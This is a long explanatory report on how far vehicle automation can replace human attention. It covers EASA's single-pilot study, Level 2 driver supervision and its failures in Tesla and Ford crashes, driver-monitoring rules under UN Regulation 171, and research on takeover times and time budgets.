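A second pilot can prevent a crash when the other becomes incapacitated. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites American accident data from the 1980s that include 51 cases of incapacitation on scheduled airline flights. In every case, the other pilot recovered the aircraft. Another 32 cases on charter and other on-demand flights led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. Charter aircraft differ from airliners in other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of crew size.

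Sudden collapse is rare, but pilots in the survey reported noticing subtler problems in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours. The survey did not define "subtle", and the answers probably included tiredness. In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect every form of it. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but they might miss confused thinking, and cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

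Flying alone may make a pilot less fit to fly. In one simulator experiment, four in five crews reported high fatigue during the solo segment, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

#### Workload

One pilot could manage routine cruise, and pilots rated the workload as comfortable or lighter. A complex system failure could raise the workload sharply, though this varied widely between crews. The pilot flying can wake the other, but people think poorly for up to 35 minutes after waking. The trial procedure barred the woken pilot from acting or joining decisions for the first 15 minutes, and most participants in one experiment found this rule hard to follow.

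Some emergencies require a pilot to act within seconds. If a cabin loses pressure rapidly at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask in that time.

In one result that favoured the manufacturers, crews who had just ended a solo segment handled an engine fire as well as other crews did. But the experiment was small, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

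#### Cross-checking

Airline pilots routinely check each other's decisions. During a simulated medical emergency, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the mistake went uncorrected until the second pilot returned and the two reviewed the decision. Software can perform predictable checks, such as whether an entered value is plausible, but Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that could replace another pilot's judgement across the full range of decisions.

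#### The 2025 conclusion and the reply from pilots

In June 2025 EASA concluded that the evidence did not sufficiently show that one pilot in cruise was as safe as two with current cockpits. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research* (2025) noted that the finding was expected because EASA had said in January that cockpits would have to change first. Goytia's *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025) reported that the agency had also moved its decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030. EASA now wants manufacturers to prove a "Smart Cockpit", which would monitor pilots and reduce their workload, on flights that still have two pilots.

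The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems meant to make up for the absent pilot, so the researchers could not judge how well those systems would work. This lack of evidence weakens the manufacturers' case more than the study, because the manufacturers are responsible for showing equal safety.

IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, went further in a paper for the UN's aviation agency, arguing that automation can help two pilots but cannot compensate for a missing one. It doubted that the new risks could ever be reduced to a tolerable level. In a more cautious statement in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, the federation called the outcome "not a final verdict". The European Cockpit Association considered the idea stalled for the time being, according to FLYER. Pilots have jobs at stake, just as manufacturers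 have sales, but the study supports the pilots' position on today's cockpits. It did not test the cockpits that manufacturers hope to build, so it cannot support IFALPA's doubt that the risks could ever become tolerable.

Flying with one pilot throughout is harder still and requires much of the technology needed to fly with none. If the pilot collapses, the aircraft must select an airport, fly there and land. Rutten and colleagues concluded that the aircraft would need to be able to fly autonomously, with the pilot mainly monitoring it and making decisions in unforeseen situations. Alternatively, a ground operator could oversee several flights and help one when needed, but this depends on a secure and reliable data link.

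### Four differences from the road

| | How open the environment is | Whether stopping is safe | How much time a person has | How well operators are trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattended metro | Closed, with every train under one control system | Usually, but not in a burning tunnel | Often minutes, with the train already stopped | Staff trained for the line |
| Road vehicle | Open to other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians | Often, but not in a live lane | Usually seconds | Most private drivers have a licence but no training on the system |
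| Cargo ship | Open, and crowded near ports | Only if the ship can hold its position or anchor | Often minutes at sea, less near land or traffic | Certified seafarers, with added training for remote work |
| Airliner | Controlled airspace, but changeable weather | It cannot stop, and has to land | Minutes for many faults in cruise, seconds for some | Licensed professionals with regular training and checks |

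Private cars operate in an open environment, leave very little time to react, and have the least trained operators. Their main advantage over aircraft is that they can stop, and a robotaxi makes more use of this because it can stop without waiting for someone on board to take over. Airliners have the most thoroughly trained operators of the four, yet EASA found no adequate substitute for the second pilot, so training cannot make up for the lack of a safe way to stop.

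### Whether every mode passes through the same stages

Transport automates in different ways, and not always by moving from manual control through supervision and standby to full autonomy. Kobe's line opened without drivers, so it had no earlier stages to pass through. Docklands trains have attendants rather than drivers on standby. Ship operators can move the crew ashore before the software makes any decisions, so a ship may have nobody on board and still be under full human control.

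Aviation differs again, because its next proposed step is to keep the pilot's role but use fewer pilots. The closest road equivalent to having one pilot on duty in cruise is perhaps a Level 3 car, but that car's fallback-ready user must stay awake, whereas the second pilot would be asleep while a colleague flies.

In all four modes, people do less moment-to-moment control as automation improves, and those who remain spend more time monitoring or waiting. How soon they can leave the vehicle seems to depend more on whether it can reach safety by itself when something fails than on how well it performs in normal conditions. Autopilots were handling long stretches of cruise well before Kobe's driverless trains ran, but an airliner has to reach a runway after a failure, while a train can usually stop where it is.

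## Supervising a system that does the driving

The driver of a Level 2 car supervises the system without an airline pilot's training, usually without a colleague to cross-check, and often with only seconds to correct what it misses.

### Why watching is harder than driving

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, then leave people the parts they don't know how to automate. One of those parts is checking the automation, so operators have to monitor a machine that is there because it does the job better than they do. Operators also lose manual skill through lack of practice, yet they need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has generally gone wrong by then. Although Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems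 may need the most operator training, car owners get almost none.

Someone driving a car by hand makes small corrections all the time, while someone supervising an automated car may go many miles on a quiet motorway without needing to touch anything. With so little to do, the supervisor becomes less vigilant. Bainbridge cited laboratory research which found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it.

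Drivers' trust in the system grows over the same period, and reasonably so, but each uneventful trip mostly shows that the system works in ordinary conditions. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, gives an example of an exception. The adaptive cruise control in a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E slows for traffic ahead, but above 65 mph it does not respond to a stationary vehicle unless its sensors have previously detected that vehicle moving. Ford set this limit to keep the car from braking suddenly for a road sign or a bridge. A driver used to the car slowing behind other traffic would naturally expect it to stop for a broken-down car too, and the owner's manual doesn't mention the exception.

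Trust affects what drivers do with their eyes and hands. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, lent people cars with Volvo's Pilot Assist for a month. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that all three groups ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with the system on than off. Two of the groups were more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first.

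*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, is still the main source for the idea that people understand a situation less well when they watch a system do a task than when they do it themselves. Participants made decisions in a simulated car-navigation task. Some had no help, some shared the decisions with an expert system in various ways, and some left every decision to the system. When the system failed, people who had worked under full automation took longer to decide and understood the situation less well than those who had worked by hand. The loss was smaller among those who had shared the decisions. Endsley and Kiris attributed it mainly to the change from active to passive processing of information. The experiment tested route choice, which is very different from emergency braking.

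As a result, drivers detect hazards late or not at all. On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise mode was travelling at about 75 mph on a motorway in San Antonio when it approached a Honda stopped in its lane. The driver ahead of the Ford swerved around the Honda, but the Ford hit it without braking and killed the Honda's driver. According to the NTSB's reconstruction, the Ford driver looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, probably at the navigation screen. In the last five seconds, he looked at the road three times, for a total of one second and never for more than 0.4 seconds at a time.

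Many drivers who crashed while supervising Tesla's Autopilot had time to avoid the crash. NHTSA estimated how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before each of 109 Autopilot crashes. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten. It was visible for less than two seconds in only eight. Because these data include only crashes, they don't show how often supervisors notice a hazard in time.

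### What happens when drivers take over

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents ADAS-TO, a dataset of 16,446 clips of takeovers in everyday driving, from 364 drivers and 99 vehicle models. The cars ran openpilot, add-on driver assistance software that either controlled the car or only recorded while the factory system controlled it. Factory systems account for about two-thirds of the clips. Each 20-second clip centres on the moment the assistance switched off and combines video of the road with the car's speed, pedal, steering and radar signals.

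Many takeovers have nothing to do with danger, because drivers also switch off the assistance to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light. Wang and Zhou removed these with automatic rules and then by watching the clips, which left 6,206 takeovers in which the car was keeping its lane or following traffic. The sorting took some judgement, and when team members relabelled 325 clips blind, the labels agreed 79% of the time.

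In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act while the system was still on. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, so this doesn't show that drivers saw trouble coming well in advance. The order of events also partly reflects how the systems work, because pressing the brake commonly switches the assistance off. Of the 308 disengagements that happened while the car was closing on a vehicle ahead, only 12 had no recorded driver input, which more clearly suggests that drivers usually ended the automated driving in these situations.

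Wang and Zhou measured danger by time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), 60 metres behind a lorry travelling at 20. The car gains 10 metres every second, so the time to collision is six seconds. The calculation assumes constant speeds, so it describes the current approach and does not predict a crash.

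In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Wang and Zhou estimate that half of the closing conflicts ended within about 2.1 seconds and three-quarters within five.

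Simple arithmetic accounts for much of the 78.5%, so the figure does not by itself show that handing over control makes driving more dangerous. Braking reduces the closing speed, but the gap is still shrinking. The time to collision starts to rise only when the difference in deceleration between the two vehicles exceeds the square of the closing speed divided by the gap. For the car and the lorry, that is 100 ÷ 60, or about 1.7 metres per second squared. If the driver brakes more gently, at 1 metre per second squared, the time to collision falls from six seconds to about four and a half before it recovers, and the car ends its approach ten metres behind the lorry. This takeover would count towards the 78.5% even though nobody made a serious mistake.

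The dataset has no matched manual driving, in which similar drivers on similar roads approach similar vehicles with the assistance off. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the assistance let the car get closer than a person would have, or whether the same drop in time to collision is normal whenever people brake for traffic. The clips also can't show what would have happened if the driver had left the system alone. They don't include the miles driven without a takeover, so they can't be used to calculate a takeover rate. Because a clip exists only if the assistance switched off, the dataset is also poorly suited to studying drivers who never react.

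Wang and Zhou used a model to partly make up for the missing comparison. They fitted a braking rule to 822 episodes after takeover. Under the rule, drivers brake in proportion to "looming", the inverse of time to collision, and brake harder at higher speeds. For the car behind the lorry, the rule gives a deceleration of about 2.7 metres per second squared. They then simulated how a driver following this rule would have handled the last second of each approach under assistance. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing faster than it would have been under the simulated driver. The odds of a takeover in the next quarter-second rose by about 20% for every 0.01 per second of extra looming, roughly the difference between a time to collision of 6.0 seconds and one of 5.7.

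This suggests that people step in when the car brakes later than they would have. The evidence is modest, because adding the extra looming barely improved the prediction of takeovers, from 0.756 to 0.765 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The rule also comes from drivers who had just dealt with a conflict, not from ordinary manual driving.

Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 severe takeovers, which had small safety margins or violent movements, and 43% of them involved a rapid approach to the vehicle ahead. In 40% of these rapid approaches, the time to collision fell below two seconds after takeover. In about 30%, the vehicle ahead was clearly visible in the video but missing, late or wrong in the recorded signals. The recordings don't show which component was at fault.

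### Separating supervised steering from emergency braking

Cars with Level 2 systems usually have automatic emergency braking as well, so a low crash rate could be due to either one. Most drivers leave emergency braking on all the time, and they don't have to supervise it.

IIHS (2024) reported two studies of the same Nissan and BMW models. One, by its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, used insurance claims. The other, by Jessica Cicchino of IIHS, used crashes that police in 17 states recorded between 2013 and 2022. The results for the Nissan Rogue were as follows.

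| Equipment on the Nissan Rogue | Insurance claims for damage to other vehicles | Front-to-rear crashes recorded by police |
|---|---|---|
| Collision warning and emergency braking | 8% lower | 49% lower |
| The same, plus adaptive cruise control | No further reduction | 54% lower |
| The same, plus lane centring (ProPILOT Assist) | No further reduction | 62% lower |

Something about the cars or their owners, rather than supervised steering, probably explains the lower crash rates in the right-hand column. Cicchino found about the same reduction on motorways, where people use the system, as on slow roads, where they rarely do. If the system had caused the reduction, it should have been larger on motorways. Cicchino identified headlights as a likely candidate, because Rogues with ProPILOT Assist more often had the better ones and the differences in crash rates were greatest in the dark.

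The BMW results were similar. Emergency braking and collision warning were associated with 13% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles, and the reduction was 25% when adaptive cruise control was added. Also adding the supervised steering system made no statistically significant difference to claims. Cicchino found no significant effect on crashes in which a BMW left its lane.

Neither study's data showed whether the system was on at the time of a crash, so a real benefit on motorways might not show up in results that cover all driving. The cars were also five to eleven years old in 2024, and newer systems may do better. So far, good evidence supports emergency braking but not supervised steering. IIHS's president, David Harkey, compared partial automation to power windows or heated seats, a convenience that buyers shouldn't mistake for a safety feature.

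### The American investigations of Tesla

Regulators have separately examined Tesla's two supervised systems, Autopilot and the more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* gives a timeline of NHTSA's inquiries up to October 2026.

| Subject | Opened | Vehicles | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot crashes with stopped emergency vehicles | August 2021 | 765,000 at first | Closed in April 2024, after a recall |
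| Whether the Autopilot recall worked | April 2024 | 2.03 million | No outcome listed |
| FSD in poor visibility | October 2024 | 3.2 million, from 2.4 million | Engineering analysis since March 2026 |
| FSD and traffic violations | October 2025 | 2.88 million | No outcome listed |

The first inquiry began with 11 crashes at scenes marked by lights, flares or cones. By the time it closed, NHTSA had recorded 13 fatal crashes that killed 14 people. Tesla disputed the agency's analysis but recalled the cars in December 2023, accepting that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update with more prominent alerts, simpler controls and a suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, nearly 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

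Delivering an update is easier than changing what drivers do. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported at least 20 crashes in cars that already had the recall update. Those crashes, among two million cars, don't show that the update failed, because nobody outside Tesla knows how far the cars drove on Autopilot. Stronger evidence comes from NHTSA's testers, who covered the cabin camera and found no difference in when the warnings began between cars with and without the update.

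The inquiry into poor visibility concerns whether the system warns the supervising driver when its cameras can't see well. FSD relies on cameras alone, and glare, dust or fog can obscure their view. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla estimated that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine.

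NHTSA's inquiry into traffic violations began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to a Xinhua dispatch in Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes, the car entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. This kind of failure is hard to supervise because the driver sees the red light, assumes that the car will stop, and learns otherwise only when the car should already be braking.

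The crashes have continued. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through a closure on Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. According to Digital Trends, the driver told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on, but they had not confirmed that it was engaged. A month later, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in the heavily redacted federal records.

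These records don't provide a basis for comparing manufacturers. Tesla filed 2,439, or about 85%, of the Level 2 crash reports that NHTSA received between July 2021 and December 2025, but NTSB suspects that differences in reporting explain much of the gap between Tesla and other manufacturers. Tesla's cars automatically notify the company of most crashes. NTSB investigated two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. Ford learned of one from a message board and the other from an NTSB inquiry.

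### Keeping the supervisor attentive

The oldest way to check that a driver is supervising the system is to sense whether their hands are turning the wheel slightly. Drivers can easily pass this check without looking at the road, and they can easily ignore it. Before a fatal crash at Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and detected the driver's hands for 25 seconds. Carmakers have since added cameras that track the driver's eyes. These are a real improvement, but how well they work depends heavily on the rules the software applies to what they record.

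Ford's camera was working in the San Antonio crash and warned the driver 29 seconds and again 8 seconds before impact. Its timer restarted each time he glanced up, however briefly. The NTSB compared Ford's system with the stricter rules that Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, applies to cars seeking its top ratings.

| | Ford Mach-E in the 2024 crashes | Euro NCAP's rules for top ratings |
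|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Many short looks away | Not counted | Counted once they add up to 10 seconds in any 30 |
| Glance at the road that resets the count | A fraction of a second is enough | 2 seconds |
| Phone held at the top of the steering wheel | Classed as looking at the road | Must be detected |

Under the European rules, the San Antonio driver would have exceeded the limit for short looks away from the road before the crash. It is less certain that another warning would have changed anything, since two earlier warnings had not.

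Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E in BlueCruise mode was doing 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone when it hit two stationary cars and killed both of their drivers. The camera recorded the Mach-E's driver as looking at the windscreen for the last five seconds before the crash, but she was probably looking at a phone on top of the steering wheel. When investigators put a man in the same position and had him stare at a phone, the system classed his gaze as on the road every time. The Mach-E's driver was also impaired by alcohol, which Ford's camera is not meant to detect.

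Camera monitoring can also fail for simpler reasons. According to Digital Trends, Tesla's manual says its monitoring does not work if something covers the camera, the light is poor, or a hat or sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. In July 2026 somebody filmed a driver in large sunglasses who was apparently asleep while the car travelled at about 100 km/h on a Canadian highway with two children inside.

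Even perfect eye tracking would miss a driver who watches the road while thinking about something else, though this may be less dangerous than looking away. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had drivers in a simulator respond to a pedestrian or a crash scene while they did nothing else, held a conversation or did a memory task. The type of hazard affected their driving more than the mental tasks did. Earlier research they review found that reading slows takeovers more than listening does, so carmakers are probably right to track drivers' eyes first.

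When a system detects inattention, IIHS asks for two kinds of alert, such as sound and light, within 10 seconds, and a third kind or an emergency slowdown before 20 seconds. According to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, systems from Lexus, Ford and General Motors met this standard. Lexus's Teammate gave its first full warning after four seconds and began to slow the car after 16. Ford's place on the list also shows a limit of the test, in which the driver looks away continuously. A driver who glances up every second or two never triggers the escalation.

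Drivers can also come to treat alerts as routine. In one study that the NTSB cites, drivers using a hands-on system received a warning to put their hands back on the wheel every 3.2 miles on average. They probably did so when warned, but evidently didn't keep their hands there.

Lock-outs go further by disabling the system, either when a driver keeps ignoring warnings or on roads where it shouldn't be used. There is little evidence on how well penalties for ignoring warnings work. Tesla introduced its stricter suspensions in the same update as its other changes, so even a clear fall in crashes would not have shown which change worked. Lock-outs by location are easier to defend because they don't depend on the driver's behaviour. Ford allows hands-free driving only on motorways that it has mapped and approved, and the NTSB considers this a sound safeguard. But the approved network included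 the Philadelphia work zone, and roadworks alone do not switch the system off.

A different approach is to leave the driver something to do. Some systems stay on while the driver makes small steering corrections, and others stop steering as soon as the driver turns the wheel. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, Alexandra Mueller surveyed 1,260 owners of both kinds. The Ford and Nissan systems share the steering with the driver, while the General Motors and Tesla systems in the survey did not. Engineering research that NTSB reviewed also suggests that drivers stay more involved when the car wanders slightly within its lane, because they can feel that it isn't perfect. This fits what Endsley and Kiris found about people who keep a part in the task. The evidence is still weak, because the survey relies on what owners say, and Ford buyers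 may differ from Tesla buyers. BlueCruise also shares the steering, but that made no difference in San Antonio because the driver wasn't touching the wheel.

The easiest thing to change is a system's name. Germany's transport ministry called "Full Self-Driving" misleading, and Tesla has offered to sell it in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving" while keeping the original name in America. An IIHS survey gives some reason to think that drivers are confused. Across three makes, the share of owners who were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%. But the makes differ in much more than their systems' names, and nobody has isolated the effect of the name. The NTSB also found that ignorance of the system was not a factor in any of the Level 2 crashes it has investigated. An honest name may help a new owner on the first day, but it will do little for an experienced owner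 whose car has behaved perfectly for a year.

### What UN Regulation 171 requires

The United States has no federal performance standard for monitoring the drivers of Level 2 cars. NTSB has recommended one that would include warnings when a driver's glances away from the road add up, and a way to distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road. Countries that apply UN vehicle rules have had a framework since 22 September 2024, when UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) came into force. It covers "driver control assistance systems", which correspond to Level 2.

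The regulation originally required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. The car also had to monitor whether they were watching the road and sound an alarm if they looked away for five seconds. Manufacturers had to ensure that drivers understood what the system could do and did not overestimate it, according to ERTICO's *New UN regulation paves the way*. The rules thus treat preventing over-reliance as the manufacturer's job, rather than leaving it to drivers to heed a warning in a manual.

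The amendments that made "Level 2++" possible lifted the hands-on requirement on motorways but kept it elsewhere. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists an April proposal to allow hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h on other roads that resemble motorways. Another April proposal would tighten driver monitoring in return, and would also add physical tests, checks on cars already in use, and mandatory reporting by manufacturers.

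The European Transport Safety Council opposes the change, arguing in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* that the new rules invite drivers to pay less attention. The research on distraction supports this argument. The council also notes that the car judges engagement by whether the driver is looking ahead. That check failed in Philadelphia, and when the driver's hands are off the wheel, the car has no second check. The rules would be easier to defend if they required Euro NCAP's count of short glances and its phone detection.

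The Dutch vehicle authority provisionally approved Tesla's FSD in April 2026, and Digital Trends expected an EU-wide vote in December at the earliest.

### Whether two watchers are better than one

Manufacturers argue that a supervised system and an attentive driver together are safer than either alone. The system does not tire and monitors every direction at once, while the driver understands unusual situations that the software handles badly. If each catches most of what the other misses, few dangers should go undetected.

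Parts of this are true. The ADAS-TO clips contain thousands of cases in which a person took over from a machine, often just as a gap was closing. Adaptive cruise control is associated with longer following distances and less tailgating, according to IIHS, and the BMWs that had it also had fewer insurance claims. A driver who watched the road as closely as before and let the car help might well be safer.

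The argument, though, wrongly assumes that the driver and the system fail independently. The system's good performance leads the driver to look away. In the IIHS study with Volvos, drivers partly replaced their own monitoring with the system's. Even paid safety drivers can do this, as the fatal crash of an Uber test car showed in 2018. Some conditions also impair the driver and the system at the same time. Low sun dazzles both people and cameras. An unlit car standing in a dark lane is hard for a driver to recognise, and Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of emergency braking to react to one at motorway speed.

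Crash rates are the fairest test, and they don't show the benefit that manufacturers claim. When researchers adjust for emergency braking, headlights and road type, the Nissan and BMW records show no clear safety gain from supervised steering. Tesla says that FSD is far safer than human driving, but a Reuters investigation, cited by Senator Markey's office (2026) in a letter to NHTSA, found the analysis behind this claim weak and misleading. A convincing study would compare crash rates with the system on and off, on the same kinds of road, in cars of the same age with the same emergency braking. It would also have to count a crash against the system if the driver took over a moment before impact.

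If supervised steering made drivers as careless as some critics fear, cars that have it should crash noticeably more often, but in the same records the Nissans and BMWs did not. The extra distraction and the steadier steering may roughly cancel out. Or people may have used these early systems too little to affect the totals. If so, the newer systems, which drivers can leave on for most of a journey, will be a much better test.

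## Taking over when the system asks

A fallback-ready user doesn't have to monitor the road for long periods, which drivers of Level 2 cars do poorly, but must switch from reading a book or watching a film to driving well within seconds of a takeover request.

### From the request to steady driving

The takeover begins before the woman reading her notes on the motorway knows about it. The system detects that the roadworks ahead are outside its design domain, and the distance at which it detects them determines how long she has to take over. If the car is travelling at 130 km/h and the cones are 250 metres away, she has about seven seconds.

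The system sends the driver a takeover request by sound, light or vibration. She looks up and moves her hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) mentions an experiment in which people took longer to move their arms back to the controls than to perceive and understand the request.

The driver can steer once her hands are on the wheel, but she may not yet know where to. She still has to see which lane is closed, check the mirror, judge the speed of the lorry beside her and choose a gap. Then she brakes or steers, moves over and steadies the car in its new lane. These stages overlap, so she may well turn the wheel before she has looked in the mirror.

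Takeover time usually means the time from the request to the first deliberate input. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) say that researchers generally count an input as deliberate when the steering angle exceeds two degrees or the brake pedal is more than 10% down. Some studies instead measure the time until the hands reach the wheel. Liang and colleagues reject that measure because the time hardly changes across situations, perhaps because the movement is largely reflexive.

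Neither measure covers how the person drives afterwards. Two drivers can both respond in two seconds, one by braking gently and changing lanes when there is room, the other by swerving into an occupied lane. To tell them apart, researchers record how close the car came to a collision, how hard it braked and how sharply it turned. Liang and colleagues counted 38 such indicators in the literature and found no accepted standard, so two studies can reach opposite conclusions about the same kind of takeover. For example, a long minimum time to collision normally counts as good, but a driver can get one by braking abruptly.

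### Takeover times measured before 2025

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 experiments, nearly all in driving simulators, and found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. Their 520 data points are averages for groups of participants, although later papers sometimes describe them as single takeovers. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and individual drivers must have varied more than that.

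The experiments that compared two conditions directly give a fair idea of what slows people down.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed before the request* | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Other traffic nearby* | 0.49 seconds longer |
| Looking at a task that needs no hands | 0.29 seconds longer |
| Request the driver could anticipate* | 0.54 seconds shorter |
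| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second shorter |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | 1.41 seconds shorter |

*Five or fewer studies.

The effect of practice matters for interpreting all the others. Most of the experiments put each participant through several conditions, so many of the recorded takeovers came from people who had just done one. An owner whose car rarely requests a takeover will be out of practice, so the averages probably overstate how well that person would respond.

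Drivers also took longer to take over when they had more time, averaging 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency and 2.25 seconds in urgent situations. Zhang and colleagues explain this by separating the ability to respond quickly from the motivation to do so. When people have time, they adjust their seat and look in the mirrors first. The same distinction may explain why the analysis found no clear effect of age, since older drivers may make up for slower reactions by responding promptly even when they don't have to.

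Eriksson and Stanton studied non-emergency takeovers, such as a planned motorway exit, in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017). Their 26 drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the system until the simulator prompted them to take over. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the simulated car was travelling at 70 mph and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over. Drivers who had been reading were slower, and their times varied more.

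The 25.7 seconds shows how long a healthy adult may take to respond to a routine request. Nothing in the experiment called for haste, so the time is not evidence that this driver would have crashed in an emergency. Eriksson worried that carmakers would apply times from emergency experiments to routine handovers. A lead time of seven seconds might then make people swerve or brake harshly when there was nothing to avoid.

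It is uncertain how well these simulator results carry over to real roads. People may respond more slowly in a simulator because a crash there cannot hurt anyone. Liang and colleagues compare the simulator results with 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, where each manufacturer's average was between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. But drivers in those cars may already have been watching the road.

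### Why designers need the slow tail

If a carmaker set the time budget at the average takeover time, a large share of drivers would take over too late. Takeover times are also right-skewed, with most people responding within a few seconds and a few taking far longer.

In one experiment in Liang and colleagues' review, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, a common skewed shape for response times, about 42% of takeovers would take longer than the average, 8% longer than seven seconds and 1.2% longer than ten. In a fleet that made a million takeover requests a year, drivers would not have touched the controls after ten seconds in 12,000 cases. The exact percentages depend on the assumed distribution, and these drivers were under no pressure, but a time budget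 well above the average can still be too short for many drivers.

Experiments can't measure the slowest, rarest takeovers. Zhang and colleagues point out that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a sleeping driver, beyond the 99.999th percentile. That means fewer than one takeover in 100,000, and many of the studies they reviewed had about 20 participants. The published averages also leave out people who never responded. Zhang and colleagues therefore decline to recommend any time budget as safe.

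Stanton concluded in the University of Southampton article that designers should accommodate the full range of response times. No time budget can literally do this, because some drivers will be asleep or ill and will not respond at all. A longer budget helps slow drivers, but the car also needs a way to cope when the driver does not respond.

### Time budgets and readiness since 2025

The budgets that Liang and colleagues found in the literature range from 5 to 15 seconds, and 7 seconds is common. From ten studies, they calculated that recommended budgets averaged 2.65 seconds before the driver's first input and 6.00 seconds after it, a period they call the takeover buffer. More than two-thirds of the budget is therefore for driving after the first input, which takeover time does not include.

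They also warn against very long budgets. A driver who looks up, sees an empty road and doesn't know why the request came may take it for a false alarm. The evidence is mixed, though. In one study they cite, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) tested 57 drivers in a simulator at 100 km/h to find a good length for the buffer. Each driver went through nine takeovers, with three traffic densities and three versions of a memory task. Every takeover request came seven seconds before the car would have hit a crash ahead.

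Nobody crashed, but denser traffic worsened takeovers on all six measures. Drivers braked harder, steered more sharply, came closer to colliding, felt more at risk, and were less satisfied with their driving and with the time they had. The memory task had weaker effects. For instance, it brought cars closer to a collision but did not significantly change how hard people braked or steered.

Liang and colleagues suggest an optimal buffer of five or six seconds, because drivers with that much time left after their first input did best. But they calculated the buffer by subtracting each driver's takeover time from the same seven seconds, so drivers with six seconds left were those who had responded within a second. Quick drivers may also be better drivers, so the experiment doesn't quite establish that this buffer is optimal. Separating the effect of the buffer from that of driving skill would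 take an experiment that gave equally quick drivers different amounts of time.

Most participants wanted more than seven seconds to take over. Someone who took three seconds to respond typically wanted a budget of about 8.7 seconds. Liang and colleagues turned these preferences into a rule for adapting the budget to each driver. It adds 6.35 seconds to the driver's predicted takeover time if the prediction is three seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is more. The rule matched participants' preferences better than a fixed seven seconds, with an average error 13% smaller. But the budget drops oddly just above the three-second mark, so a driver with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, while a slightly slower driver, at 3.1, gets only 8.4. No participant drove with an adapted budget, so its effect on safety is unknown.

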